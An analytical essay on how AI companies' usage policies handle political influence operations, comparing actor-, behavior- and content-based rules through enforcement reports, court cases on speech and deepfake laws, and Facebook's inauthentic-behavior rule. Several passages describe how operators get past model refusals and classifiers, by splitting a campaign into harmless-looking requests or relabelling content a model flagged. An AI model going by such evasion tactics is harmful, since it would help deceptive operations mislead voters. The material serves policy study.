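# Should AI usage policies target actors, behaviors or content?

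## The three approaches and what an AI company can see

A usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, is an AI company's rules for what customers may do with its models. It is part of the contract, so the company can cut off a customer who breaks it. Many of the rules cover malware, weapons or fraud, where a request often reveals its purpose. Rules against political manipulation are harder to write. An influence operation is an organized effort to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. The people who run one mostly need short, ordinary text that is often lawful and sometimes true, such as a comment about prices, a rewritten news story or a translation.

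A company has to decide what will trigger its rule. An actor-based rule depends on who the user is or works for, and might cover a sanctioned state broadcaster or anyone in a country the company does not serve. A behavior-based rule depends on how someone uses the tool, for instance to run fake personas or mass-produce posts, whatever the posts say. A content-based rule depends on what the text, image or video says or shows.

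Companies mix all three approaches. As of late November 2026, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars users of the company's model Claude from operating fake personas or hiding who sponsors a political message (behavior). It also bars them from spreading false or misleading information about candidates and parties (content) and from using Claude in regions the company does not support (actor).

### How companies enforce the rules

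Enforcement starts with the model, which developers train to decline certain requests, so a user who asks for a hundred fake testimonials from voters should get a refusal. Classifiers, automated programs that check conversations for signs of a violation, flag or block some of what the model would otherwise let through. Human investigators then look at an account's history, or at a cluster of accounts, and ban the ones they judge to be part of an operation. Anthropic may instead warn a user or slow their access, and it notes that an automatic block does not in itself mean the user broke a rule. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which cover ChatGPT and the company's other products, let users appeal if they think the company has made a mistake.

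The companies test the model's refusals before release. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave two Claude models 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, such as help with campaign material. The models responded appropriately 100% and 99.8% of the time. In a second test, Anthropic simulated longer conversations that copied the step-by-step tactics of influence operations, and the scores fell to 94% and 90%. The drop makes sense, because an operator who spreads a plan over many requests can make each one look harmless. Anthropic also wrote the tests itself, and real operators adapt to the safeguards they encounter.

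A refusal also leaves the user free to go elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI banned the account. The refusal withheld some help, but the investigators learned far more from the status report.

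In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) counted 127 distinct restrictions in the policies that 30 developers of large general-purpose models had in spring 2024. Twenty-six of the policies banned misinformation or disinformation, more than the 21 that explicitly banned sexual abuse material or other harm involving children. Klyman took this as a sign that some developers may respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm. Nine developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, banned political content such as campaigning or lobbying, while Amazon, Google and Meta did not. Rules about behavior were rarer. Five developers restricted automated posting, and one of them, AI21 Labs, forbade it on any public site where more than 100 people might see the result.

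Klyman found little to report on enforcement. Of 14 developers whose transparency reports had been compiled, ten gave some high-level detail, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven whether they gave users a reason. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Klyman pointed out that publishing a policy costs a company nothing if it does not invest in enforcement, and that a ban on a type of content makes no allowance for cases where producing it would do good.

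Companies have published more since then. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a total of 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. That total covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't show how many accounts were political or how many bans were mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish detailed case reports, which are the best evidence available on how the rules work in practice. These reports describe violations the companies caught, because a company has little reason to publicize a mistaken ban, such as that of a campaign volunteer, and can't report an operation it never noticed.

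### Actors, behaviors and content

The three-way division comes from the study of social media. *Actors, Behaviors, Content: A Disinformation ABC*, a working paper (François, 2019), set out three "vectors" of online deception. Manipulative actors knowingly run covert campaigns and disguise who they are. Deceptive behavior covers techniques, such as automated accounts and paid engagement, that let a few people appear to be many. Harmful content is the material itself, such as false medical advice or a doctored video.

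One of the paper's examples involves all three. On September 11, 2014, a set of Twitter accounts spread news of a chemical incident and toxic fumes in St. Mary Parish, Louisiana. Officials soon recognized the story as a hoax (content). Later it became clear that the accounts had worked together to imitate a spontaneous local panic (behavior). The platforms and the US government confirmed only years afterwards that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm in Saint Petersburg, had run the accounts (actor). Investigators call this last step attribution, meaning a judgment, made with a stated degree of confidence, about who is behind an operation. The false story was the first sign of the Louisiana operation, and true posts would not have provided that sign.

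François observed that different groups focused on different vectors. American public debate was mostly about identifying actors, such as Russian trolls. Technology companies had invested in policing behavior, for example through Facebook's rule against coordinated inauthentic behavior. Governments were most concerned with content, probably because any user can see a post and judge it, while few outsiders can trace an account to its owner or spot a pattern across thousands of accounts.

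Each approach has a drawback. Targeting content is difficult because human rights law protects much of the speech that governments consider harmful. Detecting actors takes cybersecurity skills, and the actors keep changing their methods to avoid detection. Policing behavior resembles filtering spam, which companies do largely out of public view. François argued that removing political accounts during an election called for much closer scrutiny than spam filtering gets.

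François concluded that each dimension matters and did not rank the three, but thought regulators exaggerated the role of content and that policies built around a single remedy, such as taking posts down, were insufficient. According to Democracy Digest's *A Disinformation ABC*, the group that commissioned the paper, the Transatlantic High Level Working Group on Content Moderation Online and Freedom of Expression, went further. It urged policy makers to concentrate on actors and behavior and to avoid basing decisions on content, since much of what people call fake news may be protected speech. In Brookings' *Adding a ‘D’ to the ABC disinformation framework*, Alexandre Alaphilippe of the research group EU DisinfoLab later proposed a fourth letter, D for distribution, meaning the way a platform's recommendations and advertising carry a message.

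AI companies have adopted the scheme. OpenAI organizes its case studies under "Actor", "Behavior" and "Completions", which means the text its models produced. But François was describing campaigns, largely after the fact. A company that bases rules on the scheme needs evidence when it makes a decision, and an AI company has different evidence from a social network.

### What an AI company sees

A social media site usually sees an operation once its posts are circulating. An AI company may see it earlier, while the operators are still choosing targets and drafting, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026). One of the report's cases involved about 70 news websites in some 20 languages, each made to look like an independent local newsroom. Anthropic's investigators traced them to a single Claude account and to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The investigators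 could see one customer rewriting the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, which a reader of a single site would not have seen.

The material can go well beyond drafts and include documents that a social network would probably never see, such as employment contracts. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking user used Claude to write pro-Russian items for a radio station, most of which looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist. The same user had Claude draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and rubrics for scoring the staff's articles. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the rubric, the user gave the weighting a neutral label and continued.

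An AI company can also see account signals, such as the language of the prompts, the hours of activity and the use of a VPN (a service that hides a user's location). OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a real campaign about data centers in which the users wrote their prompts in Chinese, connected through VPNs and uploaded a report on their own strategy. The uploaded report is strong evidence, but the other two signals are weak on their own because plenty of honest people write in Chinese and use a VPN.

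Anthropic says that it can't see an operation once it goes live, after which its investigators depend on public reporting and on data from other companies. OpenAI ran into the same limit with a user connected to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X. The user generated seven tweets with one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X by searching for matching text. One tweet from an account with more than 600,000 followers had over 150,000 views, while another from an account with 827 followers had 57. OpenAI concluded that follower counts had probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the tweets. It could not confirm how the texts had gotten from ChatGPT to those accounts. Someone reading the seven drafts when they were generated could not have told which one would be widely viewed.

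Companies also miss some activity on the production side. OpenAI began investigating one Russian operation in Africa after a lead from Meta, and Anthropic found the Central African account after a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner. Operators also switch between tools. The user in the Meta case tried Google's Gemini as well, and the Chinese "cyber special operations" behind the Takaichi campaign relied partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the maker's control. As Klyman noted, developers of these models have few ways to monitor how people use them.

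François described social networks, where everybody can see the content and outsiders can at least argue over whether the platform was right to remove it. In a chat with an AI, only the user and the company see the draft, so if the company refuses it, nobody else can check the decision.

### How far an operation spread

Since AI companies cannot watch the audience directly, they borrow a measure that works from public traces. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, which the Brookings Institution published in 2020, sorted influence operations into six categories:

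- **Category One:** the operation stays in one community on one platform.
- **Category Two:** it reaches one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform.
- **Category Three:** it reaches several communities on several platforms.
- **Category Four:** mainstream media pick it up.
- **Category Five:** celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
- **Category Six:** it leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

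The categories are based on the route a message takes, which can be a poor guide to audience size. OpenAI put the Rybar operation, which had a tweet with 150,000 views, at the top of Category Three. It put a campaign defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina, at the low end of Category Four. The campaign's typical Facebook posts drew single-digit engagement, but some regional news sites had carried its articles.

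The Breakout Scale also does not measure persuasion. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains that analysts can use it without measuring any change in the behavior of the people targeted. This makes the scale practical, but it is a weakness when assessing operations that were never meant to reach a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes this criticism and proposes a framework that would also cover one-to-one conversations with AI and slow integration into communities.

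A low category is also ambiguous when an AI company assigns it. Anthropic rated the 70 news sites Category Two. They had published at least 8,913 articles, most of which got little observable response. Anthropic says it disrupted the network before the sites could build an audience. That may be right, but given how little response the articles had drawn, the network might have kept failing anyway.

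### Four requests for the same sentence

Suppose four customers each ask a chatbot for a post built around the sentence "data centers are raising our electricity bills", which is true in the area the post is about. A resident will publish the post under her own name, and a campaign will publish it under the campaign's name. An agency will publish it through fake accounts that pose as local people. This is astroturfing, which means making paid or directed messages look like the spontaneous views of ordinary people. A foreign state's contractor will also use fake accounts.

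Here is what four possible rules would do if the company knew all the facts.

| Requester | Actor rule: no agents of foreign states | Behavior rule: no fake personas | Content rule: no false claims | Content rule: no political messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | Allows | Allows | Allows | Stops |
| Openly named campaign | Allows | Allows | Allows | Stops |
| Agency with fake accounts | Allows | Stops | Allows | Stops |
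| Foreign state's contractor | Stops | Stops | Allows | Stops |

The errors in the table are either wrongful stops, where a company refuses, removes or bans a legitimate speaker, or misses, where it leaves a deceptive operation alone. The ban on political messages wrongly stops the resident and the campaign. The ban on false claims misses both deceptive operations, because the sentence is true whoever posts it. No content rule can separate the four customers, since they all want the same words. The actor rule misses the agency, and it also blocks the contractor from unrelated uses of the model, such as filling in a tax form.

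The behavior rule makes no errors here, but the company does not know all the facts. If each customer opens a new account and types one short request, the four requests look alike, and the company can't apply either the behavior rule or the actor rule. Context can reveal the differences, such as when the agency asks for forty versions in the voices of forty invented neighbors, or the contractor uploads a plan. A careful operator who keeps the personas in a spreadsheet and asks only for the sentences reveals much less.

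A company may instead make volume the trigger, since volume is easier to see than deceit. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bar everyone, including openly named campaigns, from generating campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. If the campaign in the example added a line about how to vote and asked for five hundred versions, the rule would bar the request. OpenAI's reason is to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. Whether blocking that campaign counts as a deliberate restriction or a wrongful stop depends on whether one accepts this reason.

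The behavior rule also does well partly because of the definitions. A miss means leaving a *deceptive* operation alone, and deception is a behavior, so a well-drafted behavior rule is bound to score well. If the foreign state's contractor posted the sentence under the state's own name, the behavior rule would allow it, and that would not count as a miss. People who think a foreign government should stay out of a local argument about electricity bills, even when it identifies itself, would still want an actor rule.

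## How courts judge laws about speakers, conduct and content

American courts have spent decades deciding when a government may restrict speech because of who is speaking, how they go about it or what they say. The First Amendment restricts governments, so these rulings do not govern what an AI company puts in its usage policy. A company that refuses to draft a campaign leaflet, for example, does not violate the customer's constitutional rights.

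The company may even have First Amendment rights of its own. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited large social media platforms' ability to remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws applied to. A majority also wrote that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own rules, and that a state may not override those choices to get a better balance of views. The Florida case continues. Masnick (2026) reports in *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* that the trial judge again treated content moderation as protected but declined to decide the case without a trial.

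*Moody* was about feeds of other people's posts, and it is less clear how it applies to a chatbot that declines to write something. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, said she was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

Court rulings are useful to anyone writing a usage policy because judges have to explain which legitimate speakers a rule would stop and whether a narrower rule would work. AI companies seldom publish that kind of reasoning. But a rule that would be unconstitutional as a law may be reasonable for a company, because breaking a law can lead to a fine or prison, while a customer whom one chatbot turns away can try another.

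### Content rules and strict scrutiny

Judges are most suspicious of rules about content. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court defined a content-based law as one that applies to speech because of its topic or message. Gilbert, a town in Arizona, let people display an "ideological" sign of up to 20 square feet indefinitely. A sign with directions to a church service could be no larger than six square feet and had to come down within an hour after the service. The Court struck down the rules without requiring proof that the town disliked churches, because officials who can sort speech by subject may later use that power against opinions they oppose.

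A content-based law must normally pass strict scrutiny. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would serve that interest. Most laws fail this test. If a law regulates speech for reasons unrelated to its message, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a rule that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

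The Court narrowed *Reed* in 2022, in a case about billboards in Austin, Texas. Officials had to read a sign to tell whether it advertised something located elsewhere, but the Court held that having to read a sign does not by itself make a rule content-based. Similarly, a usage policy's rule against fake personas can be about behavior even though investigators usually have to read a user's prompts to discover the personas.

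The First Amendment also protects many false statements. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, lied at a public meeting in 2007 that he had received the Medal of Honor. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court struck down the law that made this a crime. Six justices agreed on the result, but only four applied the strictest test. Those four suggested that a public database of medal recipients would expose liars without prosecuting anyone. Governments can still punish lies in traditional categories such as fraud, defamation and perjury, where the lie usually does concrete harm. Congress then passed a narrower law against lying about medals to obtain money or another tangible benefit. This law is much closer to a law against fraud than the original, which targeted the content of the claim.

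### California's two deepfake laws

The most detailed application of these ideas to AI is *Kohls v. Bonta*, a challenge to two laws that California passed in September 2024. Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire as "Mr Reagan", made a mock campaign ad in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire". He labeled it as parody. According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by Kohls's lawyers, Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video, and the lawyers sued minutes after he signed the laws.

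AB 2839 applied to people who distributed audio or visual media around an election. It covered realistic digital fakes of a candidate that were "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, and fakes about election officials or voting equipment that could falsely undermine confidence in the result. Satire had to carry a label of a prescribed size, and anyone who received a prohibited item could sue. The law did not cover plain text, so it would not have applied to most of what an influence operation asks a chatbot to write.

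AB 2655 gave large platforms 72 hours after a user reported a fake to remove or label it, if it met the law's conditions. Candidates and officials could go to court if they disagreed with the platform's decision, but the law gave nobody a way to sue over a wrongful removal. A platform that was unsure therefore had good reason to take the post down.

Fifteen days after Newsom signed AB 2839, Judge John Mendez preliminarily blocked it, so there is almost no record of what it would have caught. He issued his final ruling the following August, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025). He found that the law was content-based because it singled out elections as a topic. It also discriminated by viewpoint, because it penalized fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that made the candidate look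 good. And it treated broadcasters, and candidates who made fakes of themselves, more leniently than other speakers.

A company could make the second mistake without noticing. A model that will invent a flattering quotation for a senator but not an embarrassing one has the same slant, regardless of how the policy is worded.

California compared AB 2839 to laws against defamation and fraud. Mendez answered that fraud requires someone to have relied on the lie and been harmed by it, while AB 2839 required only that harm be likely. Defamation law also allows only the people harmed by a statement to sue. Some of AB 2839's supporters described it as closer to a conduct rule. Campaign Legal Center's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), which announces a brief defending the law, describes a ban on deepfakes "impersonating candidates or election officers". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, in a brief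 described in the Cyberlaw Clinic's *Clinic Represents EPIC in Election Deepfake Case* (2025), compared the law to rules against impersonating officials but conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly".

Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections. He cited the robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice before New Hampshire's 2024 primary and urged people not to vote. But he thought the state had less restrictive options. It could rely on existing laws such as defamation, ban only lies about the time, place or manner of voting, or pay for public education and fact-checking.

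Mendez held that California had not met its burden of proof, but he did not find that fact-checking works. California's expert said deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, the system on X in which users add context to misleading posts.

The law's labeling provision was not enough to save it. At the required size, the disclaimer would have filled the whole screen in many videos, and Mendez wrote that requiring one on satire "would kill the joke". He also declined to remove only the size requirement, because the law would then have required labels on satire while leaving some seriously deceptive fakes unlabeled.

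Mendez also found the law too vague. An AI video of a candidate calling for open borders might hurt her with some voters and help her with others, so a speaker couldn't know in advance whether it was "likely" to harm her prospects. When he asked the state's lawyer whether the Harris parody was illegal, the lawyer took no position. This ground seems the most relevant part of the ruling for AI companies. Anthropic's rule against false or misleading information about candidates also depends on predicting how an audience will understand something, and its classifiers must apply the rule to far more requests than any court will see.

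The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked AB 2655 for a different reason. Its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) held that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from most liability for what their users post. The court therefore did not decide whether the statute also violated the First Amendment. An AI company can't count on the same protection for what its model writes, because Section 230 covers information that somebody else provides, and a chatbot's maker arguably helps create the text the chatbot produces.

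Both injunctions protect only the companies and people who sued, though California also agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any online service that Section 230 covers. The state appealed the AB 2655 ruling in September 2025. Both sides had filed briefs by March 2026, and the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute lists no decision.

### Deepfake laws in other states

A court also struck down Hawaii's differently worded version on January 30, 2026. Act 191 covered fakes that would convince a reasonable viewer, if the person distributing them recklessly disregarded the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people vote. A first offense was a petty misdemeanor. The law exempted the developers of the technology used to make a fake and largely exempted broadcasters, so its burden fell mainly on individual speakers.

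One of the challengers was Dawn O'Brien, who has about 7,500 Facebook followers. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), she wanted to post AI images of the governor holding signs, one of which would read "Satire and parody require labels". She said she would not post them while the law was in force, because she was unwilling to add the disclaimer or risk a penalty. The state took no action against her, so this wrongful stop would never appear in enforcement statistics. Users of AI models may censor themselves in the same way if they think they could lose their account over a request.

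The ruling's reasoning, quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), mostly follows that of the California ruling. The state had conceded that much of what Act 191 restricted would also be defamation, which the judge took as a sign that existing law might be enough. The state's expert preferred a ban to voter education partly because education would cost more, but the judge replied that the government may not sacrifice speech for efficiency. AI companies have no such obligation, and cost is probably a large reason they prefer broad automated rules to careful investigation.

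In Montana, a political committee called Accountability in State Government mailed out doctored pictures of politicians holding pride flags and wearing pronoun badges. The mailers drew complaints under a 2025 state law (Ibrahim, 2026, *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*). The state's commissioner of political practices dismissed the complaints on August 20, 2026, because he considered the mailers humorous or outlandish enough to count as satire. The committee still feared prosecution over its plans for the general election. On September 16 a federal judge found that the law probably violated the First Amendment and barred the state from enforcing it against the committee and Dan Bartel, the former legislator who runs its advertising. The order allowed them to run ads they had planned for that fall (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad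 law*).

I think the mailers could have done harm. A voter who glanced at one might well have believed it, and one of the legislators complained that its purpose was to deceive. The exemption for satire left the commissioner to decide, months after the first complaints, how outlandish a picture had to be to qualify.

Minnesota's law, which is still in force, makes it a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days of an election if the person knows it is fake and intends to harm a candidate or influence the result. A federal appeals court refused to block the law in February 2026 because the state legislator who asked had waited 16 months to do so (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026). In a separate challenge by X, a judge rejected the company's Section 230 claim without addressing the First Amendment (MediaPost, *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge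 To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*). Neither ruling found the law constitutional. In August 2026, The Babylon Bee (2026), a satirical website that also sued California and Hawaii, filed a suit to block New Mexico's disclaimer law.

The rulings against California, Hawaii and Montana all came from trial courts, and the challengers could credibly say they were joking. A court might be more sympathetic to a state that prosecuted someone for a realistic fake that contained no joke.

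### Speakers and their audiences

In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the leading case against speaker-based rules, the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on corporations and unions spending their own money on ads for or against candidates. The majority reasoned that restrictions on particular speakers often serve to control content. Eight of the nine justices also upheld a requirement that the sponsors of such ads identify themselves. The Court did not decide what the government may do about foreign influence.

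A lower court answered part of that question the following year. Benjamin Bluman, a Canadian lawyer working in New York on a temporary visa, wanted to donate to candidates and hand out flyers supporting President Obama's reelection. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), three judges upheld the law that stopped him, reasoning that a country may reserve participation in its elections to its own political community. The Supreme Court affirmed in 2012 without an opinion. The ban exempts permanent residents, and the judges read it as covering spending for or against candidates but not on public issues. It would not apply to a foreigner's post about data centers and electricity bills. However, an agent of a foreign government might have to register and label such a post under the Foreign Agents Registration Act.

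Foreigners outside the United States have even weaker claims. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the Supreme Court held that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. The case concerned a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court had ruled in 2013 that the government couldn't require this of American groups, but in 2020 it let the government require it of their foreign affiliates.

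Americans have a right to hear from foreign actors, which makes those actors harder to target than this suggests. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a law that required the post office to hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, a publisher, sued after the post office detained his copy of the *Peking Review*, and the Court ruled for him without dissent. The Court did not need to decide whether the Chinese publisher had any rights, because the law burdened the person who wanted to read the magazine. Many people would hesitate to put such a request on record with the government.

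*Lamont* gives much more support to an openly identified state broadcaster than to a covert network. Lamont knew what he was asking for, but someone reading a post from a fake neighbor does not know that a foreign government is behind it. The Court has also accepted some labeling of foreign material. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), it allowed the government to classify three Canadian films as "political propaganda", partly because people remained free to show them and to add their own explanation.

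*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) went further in the government's favor. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to give up control of the app or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. It assumed that the First Amendment applied, and it used intermediate scrutiny because one of Congress's aims, stopping China from collecting data on 170 million American users, had nothing to do with what the videos said.

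The government also argued that China could secretly manipulate what users saw, which is the argument most relevant to influence operations, but the Court did not rely on it. Justice Gorsuch welcomed this in a separate opinion, noting that some people may see editorial discretion where others see covert manipulation. The case therefore supports a rule about who controls a service, at least where there is a security concern apart from speech. It gives much less support to a rule that stops people from speaking because of the country they live in.

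### Fraud, impersonation and anonymity

Governments have the most freedom when they regulate deceptive conduct that does identifiable harm. In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), fundraisers for a veterans' charity had kept 85 cents of every dollar they raised. The Supreme Court had struck down laws that capped such fees, because a high fee does not prove deceit. But it unanimously let Illinois sue these fundraisers for fraud, because they had allegedly told donors that most of the money would go to veterans. The state would have to prove that the fundraisers knowingly made a false claim that mattered to donors, and that they meant to mislead them.

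That is hard to prove, and the Biden robocalls show that the outcome of a case can depend on which act a rule covers. In September 2024 the Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the consultant who commissioned the calls, $6 million for disguising the number they came from. New Hampshire charged him with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, and a jury acquitted him in June 2025. Kramer's lawyers had argued that the primary was not a real election because the national party had refused to recognize it, a question that had no bearing on the fine.

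The case of Douglass Mackey, by contrast, shows an advantage of content rules. In 2016 he posted images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. Federal prosecutors charged him with conspiring against voting rights, and a jury convicted him in 2023. An appeals court reversed the conviction in July 2025 because the government had not proved that he conspired with anyone. A narrow content rule against false voting instructions would not have required evidence of a conspiracy. Mendez suggested that California might adopt this kind of rule.

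The Supreme Court limited rules against hiding one's identity in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax outside a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio. Some carried her name, and others were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 for leaving her name off. The Court struck down the law because people may have good reasons for anonymity, such as fear of retaliation, and because the state had other laws against false statements. It did not decide that all political spending could be anonymous, so it could later uphold disclosure rules for election ads in *Citizens United*.

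The signature shows why a rule against astroturfing is hard to draft. McIntyre wrote the leaflets herself and had only a little help distributing them, but a reader might have pictured a group of parents. A rule against making one person look like several could therefore have stopped her. Yet most people would see a difference between her and an agency that invents forty neighbors, each with a name and a photograph. She didn't pose as another specific person, nobody was paying her, and she was there in person.

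The better rule would probably prohibit false identities, except ordinary pseudonyms, and prohibit concealing a paid sponsor. Requiring everyone to give their name would protect readers from some deception, but it would also stop a resident from criticizing her employer.

### The Article 19 test

Outside the United States, the usual standard is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty the United States joined in 1992. It protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". A government may restrict that freedom only if the restriction passes a test with three parts:

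- **Legality:** a published law sets out the restriction precisely enough for people to know what they may do.
- **Legitimate aim:** the restriction protects the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
- **Necessity:** the restriction is proportionate, and no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim.

The treaty binds states, but under the United Nations' 2011 principles on business and human rights, companies should respect human rights too. In 2018 David Kaye, then the UN's expert on free expression, urged platforms to base their moderation rules on this test. Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's decisions, now uses the test.

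The test fits usage policies more easily than American doctrine does, because the test has no special presumption against content rules. A precise ban on false voting dates would probably pass. A general ban on "misleading" political claims would have trouble meeting the legality requirement because it is vague. International experts on free expression, including Kaye, declared in 2017 that vague bans on "false news" are incompatible with human rights law. AI21 Labs' 100-person limit on automated posting is clear, but it would be hard to show that the number is necessary.

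Companies may find the requirement of a legitimate aim uncomfortable. Klyman suspected that some developers' rules on disinformation reflected concern about their own reputations. The treaty's list of legitimate aims includes protecting the reputations of *others*, so avoiding bad press does not qualify, although protecting people's right to vote does. To meet the necessity requirement, a company would have to explain why it banned an account when refusing one request or giving a warning might have been enough.

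### Government pressure on private companies

Private rules are no longer separate from public law if officials can get a company to do what the Constitution forbids them to do themselves. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to be lenient about an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this would violate the First Amendment if true. Officials may criticize a speaker and try to persuade companies to stop doing business with it, but they may not threaten to punish companies that refuse. In July 2025, however, an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from the lawsuit because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

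Proving that pressure caused a particular decision is harder still. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users alleged that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid and elections. The Court dismissed the case by six votes to three without deciding whether the officials had coerced anybody. Because the platforms had begun restricting such posts before much of the contact took place, and had their own reasons for doing so, the plaintiffs could not show that officials had caused the restrictions they complained about or would cause more.

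Officials sometimes say openly that they demanded a removal. In October 2025 Apple withdrew ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, and Attorney General Pam Bondi said the Justice Department had demanded the removal. The app's developer sued in December.

AI companies have come under political pressure as well. In an article from the fall of 2025, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt describe how David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of building "woke AI", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly defended the company. They argue that the administration was pressing companies to adopt the administration's definition of acceptable viewpoints. An executive order that July had required federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality". Under *Vullo*, officials may accuse a company as long as they don't threaten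 it, and the government has a good deal of freedom to choose what it buys. But a company that depends on federal contracts may find it hard to tell criticism from a threat.

If the company responded by changing how its model handles political requests, its customers would have an even harder time in court than the users in *Murthy*. Those users at least knew which of their posts had disappeared, while a customer may never notice that a chatbot has become a little less willing to criticize the government.

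## Facebook's rule against coordinated inauthentic behavior

Facebook, whose parent company was renamed Meta in 2021, has the largest public record of enforcing a behavior-based rule against political manipulation. By the end of August 2021, it had disclosed 157 covert campaigns on its services, compared with 65 for Google and 38 for Twitter (François and Douek, 2021, *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting*). Leaks and complaints have also exposed some mistakes that the company's reports leave out.

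Before the 2016 US election, the major platforms generally had no clear policy against influence operations and no team in charge of stopping them. Facebook's security team took on the job in 2017, after the revelations about the Internet Research Agency, the troll farm behind the Louisiana hoax. The company began with an actor rule. In April 2018 it removed a set of pages and accounts solely because the troll farm controlled them, whatever they had posted. But a rule like that works only once investigators know who is behind an account. In July 2018 Facebook announced a removal on a new ground, "coordinated inauthentic behavior", which did not depend on attribution. (The company had considered "coordinated inauthentic activity" but decided against the acronym.)

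By 2020 the rule had three conditions, according to older wordings preserved in Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*. Several accounts, pages or groups had to work together. They had to mislead people, for instance about who was speaking or where a message came from. Fake accounts also had to be central to the operation.

The third condition narrowed the rule most. A fake account was firmer evidence of deceit than coordination or content. Political campaigns routinely ask supporters to post the same message at the same time, so coordination alone is weak evidence of deceit. Facebook also considered content unreliable evidence. In a report that Columbia Journalism Review discussed in May 2021, the company noted that deceptive campaigns reuse real people's posts to build an audience, and that real people unwittingly share memes made by the campaigns' operators.

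### The Philippines takedown

In late March 2019 Facebook removed 67 pages, 68 accounts, 40 groups and 25 Instagram accounts in the Philippines. About 3.6 million accounts followed at least one of the pages, and the network had spent around $59,000 on ads since 2014. Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, Nathaniel Gleicher, linked the network to businessman Nic Gabunada in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From the Philippines* (2019). The Star's *Facebook removes online network in Philippines over ‘inauthentic behaviour’* (2019) noted that it was unusual for Facebook to name an individual. Gabunada had said he managed President Rodrigo Duterte's online campaign in 2016.

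Gleicher said the basis for the removal was the operators' use of fake accounts to misrepresent themselves, not what they posted. In an interview quoted in Interaksyon's *Deceptive behavior, not content, prompted Facebook crackdown*, he added that it did not matter who the operators were or whom they were fighting for. He was thus rejecting a rule based on actors as well as one based on content.

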